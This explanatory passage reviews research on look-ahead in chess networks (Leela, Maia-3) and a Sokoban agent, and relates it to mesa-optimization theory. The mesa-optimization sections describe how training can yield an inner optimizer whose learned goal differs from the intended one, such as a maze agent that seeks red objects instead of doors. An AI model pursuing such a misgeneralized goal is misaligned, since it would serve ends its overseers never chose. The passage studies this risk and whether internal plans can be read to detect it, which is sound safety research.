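Lin and colleagues' example of look-ahead comes from BT4, which is probably the same network as Leela-CF. Monroe and colleagues examined attention and features in Maia-3 but left how these support planning to later work. Running the tests of Jenner and colleagues on Maia-3 would be a useful start, although a negative result could also be due to Maia-3's smaller size.

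Miłosz and colleagues took BT4, which had learned from search, and fine-tuned it on games it played without search. With no penalty to keep it close to the original network, its typical probability of playing out a whole mate in five fell to 7% of the original value. This might suggest that look-ahead fades when a network no longer learns from search.

More likely, self-play concentrated the probability on fewer moves. The typical value here is a geometric mean, which drops sharply if even a few solutions become very unlikely. If the solutions to two puzzles have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.22. If training changes these to 0.9 and 0.0001, the mean falls below 0.01, even though the first solution has become much more likely. The penalty for dropping the original network's promising moves prevented the loss at every length of mate tested. These results concern the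 network's outputs, so they do not show whether its internal look-ahead changed.

Mészáros and colleagues cite several chess transformers that learned only from lists of moves in game records, without being given the board position. Jenner told Filan that testing whether such networks plan would be interesting but harder than studying Leela. Researchers would first have to read the board position from the network's activations, which they can do only imperfectly. These networks also tend to play worse, so Jenner was less confident that they would plan at all.

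### What the Maia study adds

Litman studied a version of Maia-3 with 23 million parameters. Like the largest version, it learned from human moves and game results, not from the output of a search. Litman varied the rating of the players it imitates without changing its weights.

At each of 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, Litman removed the network's 128 attention heads one at a time and measured how much the raw score of a chosen move changed. The average layer, weighted by these changes, indicates how deep in the network the important heads are. If half of the total effect came from layer 2 and half from layer 5, the average would be 3.5.

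As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth of the important heads increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks that attack the king and queen, and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. The important heads also moved deeper for blunders, which became less likely as the rating rose, so the higher probability the network assigned to the fork does not explain the shift.

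To find out what made knight forks different, Litman edited the positions so that the same knight move attacked only one of the two pieces. In this sample, the shift was 0.86 layers for the full fork, more than the combined shifts when the knight only gave check (0.40) and when it only attacked the queen (0.34). Two heads in later layers became much more important at higher ratings, and by 2500 they accounted for about 30% of the total effect on knight forks. One of these, in layer 5, seems to link a valuable piece to squares from which a knight could attack it and another piece at once.

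A network can learn specialized attention heads for tactics from human games, without training on the output of a search. But a knight fork is a poor test of look-ahead, because a network could find it from the geometry of the position alone. Litman did not test whether the fork's score depended on a representation of the later capture.

Sacrifices would be a better test case, because the evidence that Leela looks ahead is strongest for them. In Litman's tests, the important heads moved no deeper for sacrifices than for the best alternative moves. Maia-3 could still look ahead in the same layers at every rating, so this result isn't evidence that it lacks look-ahead.

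### From "no search program" to "tool"

Jenner told Filan that the chess project was partly motivated by existential risk, because people who work on it often worry about models that search or plan internally. Someone might try to dismiss this worry for systems that run without search:

1. No search program runs while the system chooses its actions.
2. The system therefore does not consider future actions when choosing the present one.
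3. A system that does not consider future actions does not plan.
4. A system that does not plan has no goals of its own, so people can treat it as a tool.

The evidence shows that a system can consider future actions without running a search program. Leela's policy network and the DRC both run without one, and in both, representations of later moves affect the present move. Their code contains layers of arithmetic but no procedure for generating future positions, because that procedure is in the learned weights.

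The experiments do not test whether a system without planning must also lack goals, or show that a network with look-ahead has them. Jenner thinks Leela could even compare several lines of play without explicitly representing the aim of winning, by using many chess-specific rules for what makes a line good, none of which refers to the result of the game.

Researchers cannot settle the question from behaviour either. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in a bottle. A person designed it for that purpose, but the cap does not search for ways to hold water. In their view, whether a system optimizes depends on the algorithm it runs, so researchers must examine how it works internally.

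### Why training might produce an optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches for weights that reduce the loss. A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that is itself an optimizer.

The distinction matters for safety because programmers choose the training objective but do not directly choose the one the network learns. Suppose an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where the doors are the only red objects. It could learn to look for doors or for red things, and both would earn full reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that had learned to look for red things would still navigate skilfully, but to the red objects instead of the doors.

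Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to show why varied tasks might favour mesa-optimizers. Training has a limited amount of optimization to spend, P, on N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Building a network that can do an amount x of optimization for itself costs f(x), and the rest goes into ready-made rules for the N situations. Each situation then benefits from

(P − f(x))/N + x

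Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) = 10x. With five kinds of situation, a network that uses all of P for rules gets 200 units for each, while one that uses all of P for internal search gets 100. With 100 kinds, rules provide only 10 units for each, but internal search still provides 100 because the network can apply all of it to any situation. The numbers are invented, and the model assumes that rules for one situation are useless in another. In chess, many rules carry over between positions, which makes internal search less necessary.

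In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network trained to play chess well without search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Leela now plays strong chess in one forward pass, but researchers have found only look-ahead and some evidence that it considers lines of play in parallel. Shallow look-ahead and a large store of chess knowledge may be enough to play at this level. The prediction remains open, since nobody has ruled out a rough search inside Leela.

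Hubinger and colleagues also suggested that building MCTS into a system might reduce the network's need to search internally. This may apply less to Leela's policy head, because although the full engine can rely on its external search, the policy head is still trained to predict the result of that search in one pass.

They also expected memory to favour mesa-optimizers, because a network that can store intermediate results has more time to finish a computation. The evidence of route selection is indeed stronger in the DRC, which carries a hidden state from step to step. But the DRC is also much smaller than Leela and plays a simpler game, which makes its workings easier to find.

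### Whether the Sokoban network is a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues claim that the DRC is a mesa-optimizer, and that it therefore shows such systems can exist among networks that act in an environment. As evidence, they cite how it builds and selects plans, and the strengths of its arrows, which they interpret as learned values. They also regard the filters that extend its routes as parts of a learned model of the game.

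Unlike the training reward, the values do not reflect the length of a route. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as a benign difference between the training objective and the one the network learned.

The DRC's apparent goal is the same as the game's, to put boxes on targets. Unlike the agent that learned to look for red things, it shows no sign of pursuing anything else. This limits what researchers can learn from the DRC about misaligned goals. The DRC could still be a mesa-optimizer, because the definition allows a network to have the same objective as its training.

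The agent's preference for the route that connects first, even if it is longer, is also weak evidence of a separate goal. This preference is a substitute for counting steps that takes less computation. It may add a few steps, but the agent still pushes the boxes towards their targets.

The most serious objection is that the DRC may not select among plans it has evaluated, since its routes compete on individual squares rather than as complete solutions. It is also unclear where the network explicitly represents its objective. Its filters strengthen arrows that lead to targets and weaken arrows that lead into walls, which could be a rough objective or just a set of useful rules.

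The DRC shows that a small network can learn a planning procedure that nobody programmed into it. It qualifies as an optimizer on a loose reading of the definition, since it selects routes using values that depend on whether they reach a target. It does not yet qualify on a strict reading, because nobody has found a separate objective that it uses to score whole plans. More experiments on the DRC may not settle the disagreement, because Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that there was no general and precise definition of an optimizer.

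### Limits on planning without runtime search

Removing runtime search limits how much a system can plan before each action, even if it does not prevent planning. This part of the argument from "no search program" to "tool" is correct. A network with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited amount of computation before it acts, while a runtime search can continue for as long as its operator allows. In Leela, the evidence for look-ahead is already marginal at the 7th move, and adding a search makes the engine much stronger.

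The limit applies to one forward pass, so it is less reassuring for systems that run many passes and keep information between them. The DRC can improve its plan while it walks, and a language model can draw on its earlier computations as it writes. Sandmann and colleagues note that language models trained to reason can search through possible chains of thought, and that reinforcement learning trains successful chains back into the model. Such a system may do a lot of computation before it answers, even without a separate search program.

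Jenner considers the chess results scientifically interesting but "only mildly useful for AI safety". Safety worries usually concern a search that could serve many different goals and has an explicit objective that someone could find or replace. Jenner thinks Leela is quite unlikely to contain such a search. Chess is also an unusually easy case to study, because its rules are simple and researchers can use stronger engines to work out which line of play to look for.

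A commenter on Jenner's post was more optimistic, arguing that if researchers could read the future actions that explain an AI system's current ones, they might detect a dangerous plan even if the system had no explicit objective. Jenner agreed that an explicit objective might matter less than the post had implied, but doubted that the methods would transfer easily, because in a realistic case researchers might not have a single example in which they knew why the system had acted. Jenner added that even for Leela, the results could not show whether the network was trying to win or pursuing some other aim that usually goes along with winning.
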